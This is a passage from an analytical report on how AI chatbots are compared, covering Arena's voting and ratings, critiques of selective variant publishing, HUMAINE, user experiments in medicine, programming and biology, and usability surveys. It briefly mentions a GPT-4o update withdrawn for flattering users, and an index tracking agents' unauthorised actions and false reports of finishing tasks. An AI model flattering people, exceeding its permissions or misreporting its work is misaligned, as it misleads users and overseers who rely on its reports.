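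Both products used GPT-4o, but they differed in more than their logos, so the university's logo may not explain why people trusted its version more. The university accessed the model through Microsoft's Azure cloud service, set its randomness to zero and gave it the system prompt "You're a helpful assistant." ChatGPT had OpenAI's own instructions and settings, and more features.

Many participants may have used models other than GPT-4o in one or both products. About 41% had switched the university's chatbot to another model. The results were similar among the 68 people who had never switched, so switching probably doesn't explain them. In ChatGPT, 87% used the free version, which at the time moved people to a smaller model once they had used up their GPT-4o messages. OpenAI also updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT in late April 2025, during the survey, and withdrew the update within days because it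 had made the model too flattering.

The products' privacy protections differed too. The university excluded chats from model training and processed data within the EU, so users had some good reasons for their greater confidence. They used its chatbot almost entirely for work or study, but also used ChatGPT for private purposes. ChatGPT permanently displayed a warning that it can make mistakes, while the university's chatbot showed one only on its login page.

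The study is good evidence that people viewed the two products differently, but it can't show whether the difference came from the logo, the warning, the privacy rules or the model. A crossed experiment could show this by randomly assigning people to see the same answers in one of the two designs, with or without the warning.

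## Blind votes on which answer people prefer

Blind voting hides the names of the products being compared, which people know when they rate ChatGPT against their university's chatbot. The best-known example is Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, a website that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, launched in 2023 and later turned into a company. Arena reported in June 2026 that it had more than 10 million monthly users and had collected over 82 million votes. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google routinely cite its rankings when they launch models, according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026).

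### From votes to ratings

A visitor to Arena types a question, sees answers from two unnamed models side by side, and votes for one or declares a tie. The vote doesn't count if a model has revealed its identity.

Simply counting wins would reward models that happened to face weak opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that people also use to rank players in sports and online games. It gives each model a rating, R, and assumes that the chance of A beating B depends only on the gap between their ratings:

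P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A 15-point lead means winning about 52% of votes, and a 100-point lead means winning about 64%. Arena finds the ratings that best fit all the votes together, so it can compare two models even if no one has voted between them. If A wins 64% of votes against B, and B wins 64% against C, then A is rated 200 points above C, and the formula predicts that A would win 76% of votes against C.

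Establishing a small lead takes many votes. If a model has 1,200 votes against opponents of similar, known strength, its rating has a standard error of about 10 points. The gap between two such models has a standard error of about 14 points, so a 15-point lead could easily be due to chance. Arena accounts for this by ranking each model by how many others are clearly better, so models whose rating ranges overlap can share a place.

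### What voters can judge

A vote shows which answer someone preferred at first reading, on a topic they chose. People often ask questions because they don't know the answer, so a confident but wrong answer can win the vote. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) cites earlier research in which human raters gave too little weight to factual errors and favoured answers that sounded assertive.

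Voters may also respond to an answer's length and layout. LMSYS (2024), the group that ran Arena at the time, introduced an adjustment for answer length and for the number of headings, bold phrases and list items. In simplified form, it adds a term to the Bradley-Terry model:

log-odds that A wins = (A's strength − B's strength) + g × (difference in style)

If long answers tend to win no matter which model wrote them, g accounts for that advantage and the ratings reflect the rest. But an answer may be long because it covers something the other one missed, and then the adjustment removes some of the credit the model deserves.

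Arena has since found other biases. In March 2026 it began turning 10% of its ordinary chats into comparisons partway through. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, voters in these comparisons favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model they had just been talking to. Arena corrected for both biases in May.

The mix of topics on Arena depends on who visits. One sample of 33,000 conversations had dozens of questions about Star Trek and none that mentioned Chaucer. Arena also tests models outside the apps that most people use, so we can learn little from its votes about an app's price, memory or reliability. We need user experiments and surveys to find out whether a product helps people finish their work, or still satisfies them after a month.

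### Releasing the best of several variants

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed criticism of Arena. The team included researchers from several universities, but its leading members worked at Cohere, a developer whose models Arena ranks. They combined data that Arena had published, data it had shared with Cohere and old copies of the leaderboard, covering about 2 million votes and 243 models from 42 developers.

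These data left out private tests, in which developers try unreleased models on Arena's visitors under code names. To find them, the team collected 5,864 random comparisons from the site between January and March 2025 and asked each model who had made it. Asking this invalidated the vote, so the study did not affect the ratings. The team attributed a model to a company if its answers consistently named that company, which is reasonable but imperfect.

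Singh and colleagues counted 27 private variants from Meta and ten from Google in the months before Meta's Llama 4 release. Meta had another 16 on Arena's leaderboard for questions about images. The study covered only the three months just before that release, so it can't show that Meta usually tests more variants than its competitors.

Publishing only the best of several variants inflates a rating, just as publishing the best of several runs inflates a benchmark score. Suppose a developer tests ten equally good variants, and chance shifts each rating with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest of the ten ratings will on average be 1.54 standard deviations, or about 15 points, above the true value. The average excess is about 20 points with 27 variants, and zero for a rival that enters one equally good model.

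The variants usually differ in quality too. If their true ratings also have a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest-scoring of ten will score about 22 points above the average variant, and half of that lead will be real. Arena argues in its reply that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. This is a fair defence of private testing, but it doesn't justify counting the half of the lead that comes from luck.

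Singh and colleagues also tried this on Arena itself. They submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. Arena objected, correctly, that the uncertainty ranges for the identical copies overlapped, so the gap was ordinary noise. But a developer that can choose which score to publish still benefits from that noise, because it can publish the higher score.

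The size of the benefit is more disputed. Singh and colleagues say in one place that testing ten variants added about 100 points in their simulation, and in another that testing 20 added about 50. Arena replied that the simulation used an arbitrary amount of variation, and estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes. A rough calculation supports Arena. With 3,000 votes, the standard error is about 6 points, and the best of 50 equal variants would score about 14 points too high. Gains of 50 or 100 points would require large differences in quality between the variants. Still, a gain of 11 points can move a model up several places when scores are close.

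Arena also says the bias disappears as new votes come in. How quickly this happens depends on whether the old votes still count. If the lucky variant had 1,200 votes before release and gets 2,000 afterwards, pooling them reduces the 15-point excess to about 6. Using only the new votes would remove it immediately.

The two sides also disagree about whether private testing was secret. LMArena told developers in its *Chatbot Arena Policy* that they could test unreleased models anonymously, and Arena says this rule had been public since March 2024. But Arena promised in its reply that a future policy would "explicitly state" that every developer could test several variants, which suggests that the existing policy had not made this clear. Cohere did get access, and Arena says it tested nine unreleased models for the company in early 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI.

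The public could not download the version of Llama 4 that had earned the high score. Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that this version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Arena then added the public version to the leaderboard separately.

### Unequal data

Singh and colleagues found that Arena showed some developers' models far more often than others'. A single model from OpenAI or Google appeared in up to 34% of a day's comparisons, while the maximum for Reka, a small developer, was 3.3%. Arena says in its policy as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, that it shows new and leading models more often, partly to give visitors a better experience. It also says that it reweights the votes so that unequal exposure does not bias the ratings.

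Exposure still has commercial value, because a developer that runs its model on its own servers receives every question Arena sends it. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of Arena's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) had together received 29.7%. Arena objected that open models made up 40.9% of the total, not 8.8%. The disagreement is mainly about which models count as open. The study's 8.8% covered only fully open-source models, which release more than their weights, and adding the open-weight models brings the share to 38.6%.

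Data from past votes can help a developer prepare for future ones, partly because some questions recur. For example, 7.3% of the questions Cohere received from Arena in December 2024 appeared again word for word in January.

Singh and colleagues measured the benefit by fine-tuning a small model three times, changing only the share of Arena data in the training mix. They compared each version with one of Meta's small models on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from Arena's visitors.

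| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled while general knowledge did not improve. Arena objected that an AI judge, not human voters, chose the winners on ArenaHard. Singh and colleagues note that ArenaHard's ranking of models correlates very closely with Arena's. Even so, training on Arena data might raise a model's win rate more with the AI judge than with people. The experiment is good evidence that this training helps with Arena's kind of question, but it doesn't show how many rating points a frontier developer would gain, especially one that already has millions of conversations from its own users.

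Removing old models can also distort the ratings. Singh and colleagues found that Arena had almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. The mix of questions was also changing. The share in Russian, for instance, rose from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. A model that Arena retired early keeps a rating based mostly on older kinds of question, and reweighting can't add votes on questions the model never received. In a simulation with four models and a changing mix of tasks, retiring one model halfway through changed the final ranking.

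### Arena in 2026

Arena has adopted some of the critics' recommendations, but not the one they considered most urgent, which was to publish every score.

| What Singh and colleagues recommended | Arena's policy in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every private variant's score | Developers get the results privately and can withdraw an unreleased model. They can't stop the test of a public one. |
| Limit the number of private variants, for example to three at a time | Any developer can test several, as far as Arena's capacity allows. |
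| Retire equal shares of proprietary, open-weight and open-source models | Arena may retire a model if, for example, the same developer has a newer one or rivals offer better and cheaper ones. |
| Choose pairings that reduce uncertainty fastest | Public models usually have equal chances of appearing, with increases for new and leading ones. |
| List all retired models | Arena keeps a public list. |

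Since September 2025, if a model was tested privately before its release, Arena has also marked its score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. Readers can tell from the label that the score may reflect selection, but they still can't see how many variants the developer tried.

Arena now earns money from the companies it ranks. The Next Web reports that its paid evaluation service, which it sells to AI developers and other businesses, reached $100 million in annualised revenue in June 2026, eight months after launch. In October, investors valued Arena at $3.1 billion, according to HedgeCo.Net's *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). These figures don't show that paying customers get better ranks. Outsiders can check part of Arena's work because it has published its ranking code and some of its votes, but they can't check the private tests, where a conflict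 of interest would be hardest to see.

Arena has also begun to measure things other than preference. In June 2026 it launched a leaderboard for agents that uses signs of success or trouble in real sessions, such as whether users have to correct the model. One measure at first counted only whether a model fixed a mistake after a correction, so a model that made more mistakes had more chances to pass, and one that made none earned no credit. Arena changed this measure in September. In October it added an Alignment Index, which tracks failures such as unauthorised actions and false reports of having finished a task.

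### HUMAINE

Arena's voters are self-selected, and we know little about who they are. Petrova and colleagues tried to correct this with HUMAINE, a study in which 23,404 people in the UK and the US compared 28 models. The researchers work for Prolific. According to Sacra's *Arena owns model feedback loop*, Prolific's main business is selling access to verified human participants. The company therefore benefits if people conclude that website volunteers are not good enough for judging models. It has released the data, so others can check the analysis.

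Petrova and colleagues recruited people from 22 groups, defined by age, ethnicity or political affiliation within each country, and paid them £9 an hour. Each participant chose a topic and exchanged at least three messages with two unnamed models, which always received the same message. Participants then picked a winner or declared a tie on five questions: how well the models did the task, how they communicated, how smoothly the conversation went, how trustworthy, ethical and safe they were, and which was better overall.

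Sending identical messages keeps the two conversations comparable but makes them less natural. If one model asks a useful question and the participant answers it, the other model receives an answer to a question it didn't ask. This could penalise a model for asking questions that would help in ordinary use.

The researchers used a version of the Bradley-Terry model that allows for ties:

P(A wins) = e^η / Z, P(tie) = ν / Z, P(B wins) = e^(−η) / Z, where Z = e^η + e^(−η) + ν

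Here η is A's advantage with a particular voter, and ν is how readily people declare ties on that question. The advantage combines the general difference in skill between the models with adjustments for the voter's age, ethnicity and politics. To get an overall ranking, the researchers weighted these adjustments by each group's share of the population in census data. For example, if people over 55 made up 30% of the sample but 40% of the population, their preferences would count for 40%.

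Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 models on this measure. A DeepSeek model was second, and many of the lower places were too close to call. At the time, Gemini ranked only 13th on HELM, a collection of technical benchmarks.

Age divided voters more than ethnicity or politics did. On average, a model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.3 for ethnic groups and 1.5 for political ones. Magistral Medium, from the French developer Mistral, ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those over 55. In the UK, the same age groups ranked it second and tenth. Some of these differences will be due to chance, since each group made only about 1,800 to 2,600 comparisons among 28 models. But chance should have affected the ethnic and political groups at least as much, so it probably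 doesn't explain why age mattered more.

The tie rates matter most for claims about safety. Participants declared a tie 65% of the time on trust, ethics and safety, but only 10% of the time on the overall winner. For two equally good models, the formula gives a tie rate of ν / (2 + ν), so these rates correspond to a ν of about 3.7 and 0.2. Most of the conversations probably gave people nothing to judge on trust, ethics or safety, although the models may instead have been about equally trustworthy. Over 70% of the conversations were requests for information, and a chat about football or a recipe seldom reveals whether a model would help a criminal or deceive its user, so winning these votes does not show that a developer's models are safer.

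HUMAINE's method is more careful than Arena's, but it still measures first impressions, since the median session took about 15 minutes. Petrova and colleagues also accessed the models through a third-party service with default settings, so participants did not use the developers' own apps.

### When one ranking does not exist

Weighting by census data determines how much each group counts but still produces a single ranking. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains why the votes may not fit any ranking. In its example, English and Spanish speakers compare three models, and the winner of each pairing gets 80% of the votes.

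| Pairing | English speakers prefer | Spanish speakers prefer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 against 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 against 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 against 3 | 1 | 3 |

English speakers rank model 1 first, model 2 second and model 3 third. Spanish speakers prefer model 1 to model 2, model 2 to model 3, and model 3 to model 1, so any ranking puts at least one model above another that they prefer to it. If each pairing had the same number of votes from Spanish speakers, Bradley-Terry would give the three models the same rating and predict a 50–50 split for every pairing, although each actual split is 80–20.

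In such a cycle, adding a copy of one model can also change the order of the others. If someone enters a second copy of model 3, model 1 faces another opponent that beats it, and model 2 faces another opponent that it beats. Bradley-Terry now ranks model 2 first and model 1 last, although Spanish speakers still prefer model 1 to model 2 by four to one. This is another reason to worry about developers that enter many similar variants.

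A maximal lottery avoids these problems. It gives each model a probability instead of a rank. The probabilities are chosen so that a model drawn at random using them would win, on average, at least half the votes against any single opponent. For the Spanish speakers, each model gets a probability of one third. Adding copies of model 3 would only split its third between the original and the copies.

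However, maximal lotteries can be very sensitive to who votes. If 51% of the voters in this example speak English, model 1 beats both rivals overall and gets a probability of 100%. If 49% do, models 1 and 3 get almost half each. In the first case, a Spanish speaker who receives model 1 would prefer model 3 in 80% of cases.

Khalaf and colleagues therefore propose "robust lotteries", which maximise the lowest win rate across all groups and pairings. In this example, the robust lottery gives model 1 a probability of two-thirds and model 2 one-third. Its win rate never falls below 40% in either group, compared with 20% for model 1 alone. When they divided real Arena votes into four groups by language, the ordinary lottery put all its probability on Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the robust one spread it over Gemini and models from DeepSeek, Meta and Anthropic.

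A company that has to buy one assistant has little use for a lottery, but it can use the underlying results to see how often each model beats each rival among people like its own staff. Testers should publish these results for every group large enough to measure, though they still have to decide which groups to separate. Dividing votes by language would not have revealed the differences between younger and older people that Petrova and colleagues found.

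## User experiments and surveys

In a user experiment, researchers give people a task and an AI system to help with it, then measure how well they do. In a survey, researchers ask a product's users what they think of it, but people can like an answer and still do the wrong thing with it. Experiments are usually better evidence of usability because the researchers decide who uses which system. However, most experiments compare using AI with not using it, and few compare one developer's system with another's.

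### Medical advice with and without a user

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots help people decide what to do about symptoms. The researchers gave 1,298 adults in the UK up to two of ten scenarios each, ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. Participants chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the right action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

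The researchers randomly assigned participants to OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3, Cohere's Command R+ or a control group, and collected 600 responses from each group. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, and most used a search engine or the National Health Service website. The three models shared one interface, so participants could not tell which model they had. The researchers also gave each model the full scenarios and the same questions with no user involved.

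| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone: named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% | – |
| Model alone: chose the right action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% | – |
| With a user: a relevant condition came up in the conversation | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% | – |
| Relevant conditions in the person's final answer, on average (95% range) | 0.42–0.54 | 0.39–0.50 | 0.34–0.43 | 0.55–0.67 |

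Participants named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases with each model. The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming one that model users had. About 43% of all participants chose the right action, and no model's users differed significantly from the control group on this.

The researchers read 30 conversations closely and found that 16 users left out important details in their first message, and only seven of those users mentioned more symptoms later. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, so they chose among the suggestions hardly better than at random. The models also made mistakes. When two users described the symptoms of a brain bleed in very similar words, one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie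 down in a dark room.

The ranking of the models changed at every stage. Llama 3 was best at naming conditions when tested without users, Command R+ mentioned a relevant condition most often in conversation, and GPT-4o's users named relevant conditions most often in their final answers. The differences in conversation could easily be due to chance. The gap between the final answers of GPT-4o's and Command R+'s users is about 2.5 standard errors, so Command R+ may have been worse at conveying its suggestions to users.

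The models' scores on multiple-choice medical exam questions were largely unrelated to their users' scores on the same conditions. The models sometimes scored above 80% where their users scored below 20%, so exam questions alone would not have revealed the users' low scores.

This experiment is unusual in comparing different developers' models, but it does not compare their products, because all participants used the researchers' interface rather than an app such as ChatGPT. The models are also old. Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and none of the three models could reason at length before answering. Newer models may be better at asking for missing details, but researchers would have to test this with real users.

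### Newer medical trials

*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (August 2026) still relies on Bean and colleagues for its evidence about the public. Most of the newer tests it cites examine chatbots without users. In one, ChatGPT Health recommended an evaluation within 24 to 48 hours, instead of a trip to the emergency department, for more than half of the emergencies. The paper argues that such tests start too late, after someone has already turned a patient's experience into a clear description. It cites a classic study of 80 new patients in which doctors' diagnoses from the referral letter and the patient's history matched the final diagnosis in 66 cases. A chatbot that doesn't draw out the history therefore misses much of what a doctor would use.

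A much larger trial could help fill the gap. *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China* enrolled 6,360 people between April and July 2025 to compare DeepSeek's models with ordinary web search. Its results do not seem to be public yet. They would show whether somewhat newer models help the public more, but they can't be used to rank developers because the trial included only one developer's models.

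Experiments with trained users have had mixed results. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 68 students diagnosed difficult cases with or without a model. Students with a model ranked the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without one. On a case of a rare blood vessel disease, the figures were 85.3% and zero. Medical students probably know better than the public which symptoms to report and which suggestions are plausible. The cases were also harder to solve without a model than the common conditions in the British study.

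But a large trial in Kenyan clinics, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, found no clear benefit to patients. It randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to use the medical record system with or without AI assistance. Treatment failed for 2.2% of the 4,693 patients in the AI group and 2.0% of the 4,654 in the group without AI. After adjustment, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the 95% range ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. Both trials compare AI with no AI, so they don't show which developer's model a clinic should choose.

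### Programmers who won't work without AI

In early 2025, METR asked experienced open-source programmers to list tasks from their own projects, then randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer.

In August 2025 METR began a second experiment with newer tools, covering 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimates that AI reduced the time per task by 18% for the ten programmers who had also taken part in the first experiment and by 4% for the 47 newcomers. The intervals for both estimates include no effect, ranging from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase for the returning programmers and from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase for the newcomers.

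METR thinks the true speedup is probably larger, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, and one finished none of the tasks on which METR had barred its use. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to take part. Some participants ran AI agents in the background while working on something else, so they struggled to say how long a task had taken.

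A reanalysis supports METR's suspicion about the missing tasks. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a speedup of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that the programmers had expected AI to shorten substantially. If programmers mostly withheld tasks of that kind, the experiment would have understated the speedup.

The experiment compares working with AI to working without it, and the participants used various companies' tools. But a trial of Anthropic's Claude Code against OpenAI's Codex could fail in the same way. Programmers who rely on one of them might refuse to use the other for half their work, or save their hardest tasks for days when they can use their favourite. METR is considering shorter and better-paid experiments, and a return to fixed tasks that participants can't choose. Both changes would make a comparison of products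 fairer, although fixed tasks are less like a programmer's normal work.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

Models that are easier to use are also easier to misuse. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how much AI helped 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks, participants worked on five tasks that together modelled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half, chosen at random, could use the web but no AI. The other half could also use models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

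Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. But the AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five individual tasks. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group (p = 0.059). For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked, more of the AI group than of the other group reached the step. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI raised the chance of success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

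The main result is weak evidence that AI gave no help, because so few people in either group succeeded. The researchers had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the actual rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion. The partial results suggest that models now more than a year old gave a modest benefit.

The participants' habits may also have limited the benefit. Forty percent of the AI group never uploaded an image, although many laboratory problems are easier to show than describe. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, and the AI group's opinion of AI fell between weeks two and eight.

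The trial can't be used to rank the three developers, because participants could switch between their models at any time. Participants also gained access to new models from OpenAI and Anthropic in August, before the trial ended. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes all three developers, helped fund the trial and had a seat on its advisory board, but Hong and colleagues say that funders had no authority over the design.

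### The experiment a usability ranking needs

To rank products on usability, researchers should randomly assign people to them, as Bean and colleagues did with models. For example, they could assign people to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini and give them tasks such as disputing a bill, checking a lease and correcting a spreadsheet. The researchers should choose the tasks and define success before seeing any results. Ideally, no developer would know the tasks in advance.

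The outcomes should cover the three parts of ISO's definition of usability: effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction. To measure effectiveness, assessors who don't know which product a participant used can judge whether the task succeeded and count the errors. They should separately count errors the participant didn't notice, because someone who knows a task has failed can try again. To measure efficiency, researchers can record time and cost, but they must include participants who gave up. Otherwise, a product that makes people give up on difficult tasks would look fast.

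Satisfaction can't replace the other outcomes. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians and ten laypeople rated ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude's answers to medical questions. The physicians saw clear differences and rated ChatGPT the most accurate, while the laypeople rated all three favourably, with little difference between them. ChatGPT's more accurate and complete answers, as judged by the physicians, tended to be harder for laypeople to understand. With so few raters, these results are only tentative, but they fit Bean and colleagues' finding that people have difficulty picking out the right suggestions.

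Researchers should hide the brands where they can, because people may trust a familiar name, as the comparison of ChatGPT with a university's chatbot suggests. Putting every model behind the same plain interface hides the brand, but it also removes the menus, file handling and memory that can make one product easier to use than another. A thorough study would therefore test the models both in a shared interface and in their own products. Comparisons of agents should likewise use both a shared harness and each developer's own.

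The effect of familiarity is harder to remove. Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* reports that 44% of US adults had used ChatGPT by February 2026, compared with 24% for Gemini and 6% for Claude. A random sample would therefore include far more people practised with ChatGPT than with Claude, and random assignment would not change that. Researchers could recruit only people who have used none of the products, or give everyone equal training and report results separately by experience. Hong and colleagues gave all participants four hours of training that favoured no developer. How much training to give depends on the claim being tested, because the easiest product on the first day may not be the easiest after a month.

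Each product should stay the same throughout the experiment, so researchers should test all of them within the same few days and start again if one changes.

Finally, researchers have to decide how to treat product failures. In a study of medical advice, Bean and colleagues replaced 98 participants because GPT-4o or Llama 3 had failed to respond in time. This was sensible because the study was about medical advice and the fault lay in the connection to the models. A usability study should count failures of the product itself against the product, along with participants who quit in frustration. In the medical study, a similar number of people, between 20 and 30, dropped out of each group after starting, so dropouts probably did not distort the results.

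### How many people it takes

If two products have success rates p and q, the number of people needed for each is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

Telling a success rate of 60% from one of 55% takes about 1,530 people per product. The calculation is (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.24 + 0.2475) / 0.0025, where 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real (80% power). Telling 60% from 50% takes only about 385 people per product. Comparing three products involves three pairs, and correcting for this raises the 1,530 to about 2,040.

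By the same formula, Bean and colleagues' 600 responses per group were enough to detect gaps of about 8 percentage points between models. Their study could show that the models did much worse when working with users than on their own, but it could easily have missed a 4-point difference between two developers' models.

Giving each person several tasks reduces the number of people needed, but not in proportion to the number of tasks, because someone who is good with computers will tend to do well on all of them. With ten tasks each and a correlation of 0.2 between one person's results, the study needs about 430 people per product, rather than the 153 given by dividing 1,530 by ten. Researchers can reduce the number further by having each person use both products on different tasks, in random order, but people may learn something from the first product that helps them with the second.

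Samples of this size are affordable for short online tasks. Bean and colleagues paid each participant £2.25, so paying 3,060 people would cost about £6,900. A comparison based on the biology trial would be harder to afford. If 5% of novices completed the core tasks with one developer's models and 10% with another's, detecting the difference would take about 430 people per developer, each working in a laboratory for eight weeks.

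Simulated users are much cheaper than real ones, but so far they are a poor substitute. Bean and colleagues repeated their experiment with GPT-4o playing the patient. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did, and their scores did not predict which scenarios real people would find hard. Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI*, had 40 people shop with Amazon's assistant, Rufus, and then had AI agents imitate each of them. The agents usually made the same decision about whether to buy something, but only about 2% of them chose the same product as their human counterpart. Simulations like these may help a company find confusing features before it recruits testers, but they can't yet show which of two products people would use more successfully.

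### Usability questionnaires

The System Usability Scale is a standard questionnaire with five positive statements about a product, such as that it is easy to use, and five negative ones, such as that it is unnecessarily complex. People rate their agreement with each from 1 to 5. The scorer subtracts 1 from each rating of a positive statement and subtracts each rating of a negative statement from 5. Adding up the results and multiplying by 2.5 gives a score from 0 to 100. Someone who answers 4 to every positive statement and 2 to every negative one gives the product 75. The score is not a percentage and should be compared with those of other products, which average 68 across more than 500 products.

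Lewis and Sauro, in *The User Experience of AI-Based Chat Software (2025)*, used the scale in a survey of 153 Americans. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all scored in the mid-70s or higher. Gemini scored highest, at 81.5, but with only about 50 people per product, none of the differences was statistically significant. Each product's users rated only that product, and the groups differed in how many activities they reported on a ten-point checklist of technical activities. Claude's users averaged 7.0, Gemini's 5.8 and ChatGPT's 4.7. This difference could make Claude's score too high relative to the others if technically skilled people find all software easier to use, or too low if they are more demanding.

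The same firm, MeasuringU, surveyed 420 users of four chatbots in May 2026, according to Scott's *You Finally Have a Yardstick for AI Chat*. Usability scores were within 3.1 points of each other, again with no significant differences. The chatbots differed more on the Net Promoter Score, which is the percentage of people very likely to recommend a product (9 or 10 out of 10) minus the percentage unlikely to (6 or below). Claude scored 28 and ChatGPT 7. Scott calls this gap real, but if the 420 people were divided evenly among the products, the difference between two of these scores would have a standard error of about 11 points, so chance could only just explain a gap of 21.

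The System Usability Scale was designed long before chatbots. It measures how easy a product is to use, and a chatbot that confidently gives false answers can be very easy to use. Researchers have developed questionnaires for chatbots, and *Chatbot Usability Scale in Chinese Users* (2026) adapts one of them for use in China. But questionnaires capture only what users have noticed, so researchers still need to check whether the chatbot's answers are correct.

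### Why satisfied users are not a fair sample

*Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) surveyed users of seven chat platforms in late 2025. It received 388 responses, largely through Reddit, and based its comparisons on the 237 people who answered after the survey added DeepSeek and Mistral as options. Respondents gave a rating from 1 to 5 to each platform they had used in the previous six months.

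| Platform | Ratings | Average satisfaction | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 45 | 3.80 | 3.50–4.10 |
| ChatGPT | 139 | 3.78 | 3.60–3.97 |
| DeepSeek | 40 | 3.78 | 3.51–4.04 |
| Gemini | 88 | 3.51 | 3.31–3.71 |
| Grok | 26 | 3.50 | 3.14–3.86 |
| Mistral | 19 | 3.32 | 2.72–3.92 |
| Llama | 21 | 2.95 | 2.39–3.52 |

The top three platforms have similar ratings, but the sample is too small to support Awan and colleagues' conclusion that they have reached parity in user satisfaction. The margin of error on the gap between Claude and ChatGPT is about 0.35 points either way, which is larger than the gap between ChatGPT and Gemini. Llama's low score may also be weak evidence about Meta, because most Llama users in the survey reached the model through other companies' software.

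The 100 people whose first chatbot was ChatGPT rated it 4.16 on average, while the 39 who had come to it from another tool rated it 2.82. Awan and colleagues suggest that people's first tool sets their expectations. People who started elsewhere may also have had different needs, or kept ChatGPT only as a backup for a tool they preferred. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

The average rating depends heavily on the mix of users. About 72% of ChatGPT's users had started with it, whereas only 29% of Claude's users had started with Claude. If only 29% of ChatGPT's users had started with ChatGPT and each group kept its average rating, ChatGPT would score about 3.2 instead of 3.78. The tie between the two averages is therefore weak evidence about how the products compare, though this calculation doesn't show that Claude is better.

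People who dislike a product tend to stop using it, which removes their low ratings from survey averages. Suppose 1,000 people try product A, which 600 would rate 5 and 400 would rate 2. Their employer requires them to use it, so they all stay, and the average rating in a survey is 3.8. Another 1,000 people try product B, which 400 would rate 5 and 600 would rate 2. If 500 of the dissatisfied people leave before the survey, B's average is 4.4, which is higher than A's even though fewer people liked B.

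Larger surveys have the same weakness, and they rank different products first. The American Customer Satisfaction Index's *AI Platforms* (2026) gave Gemini 76 out of 100 in March 2026, Microsoft's Copilot 74, and Claude and ChatGPT 73 each. TechRadar's *Claude wins out in major user satisfaction survey, beating Gemini and ChatGPT* reports that the polling firm YouGov put Claude first between March and July, with a net score of 56.2 against 46.5 for Gemini. YouGov included former users, which reduces the bias from dissatisfied people leaving. But it still surveyed only people who had chosen to try each product, and Claude's users skew young. Pew found that 10% of American adults under 30 had used Claude, compared with 1% of those aged 65 or over.

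Researchers can improve surveys by including former users as well as current ones, recording which tool people started with and who pays for it, and comparing people of similar age and skill. These steps don't fully replace random assignment, because people may choose a product for reasons the researchers didn't ask about.

### Usage data, speed, outages and accessibility

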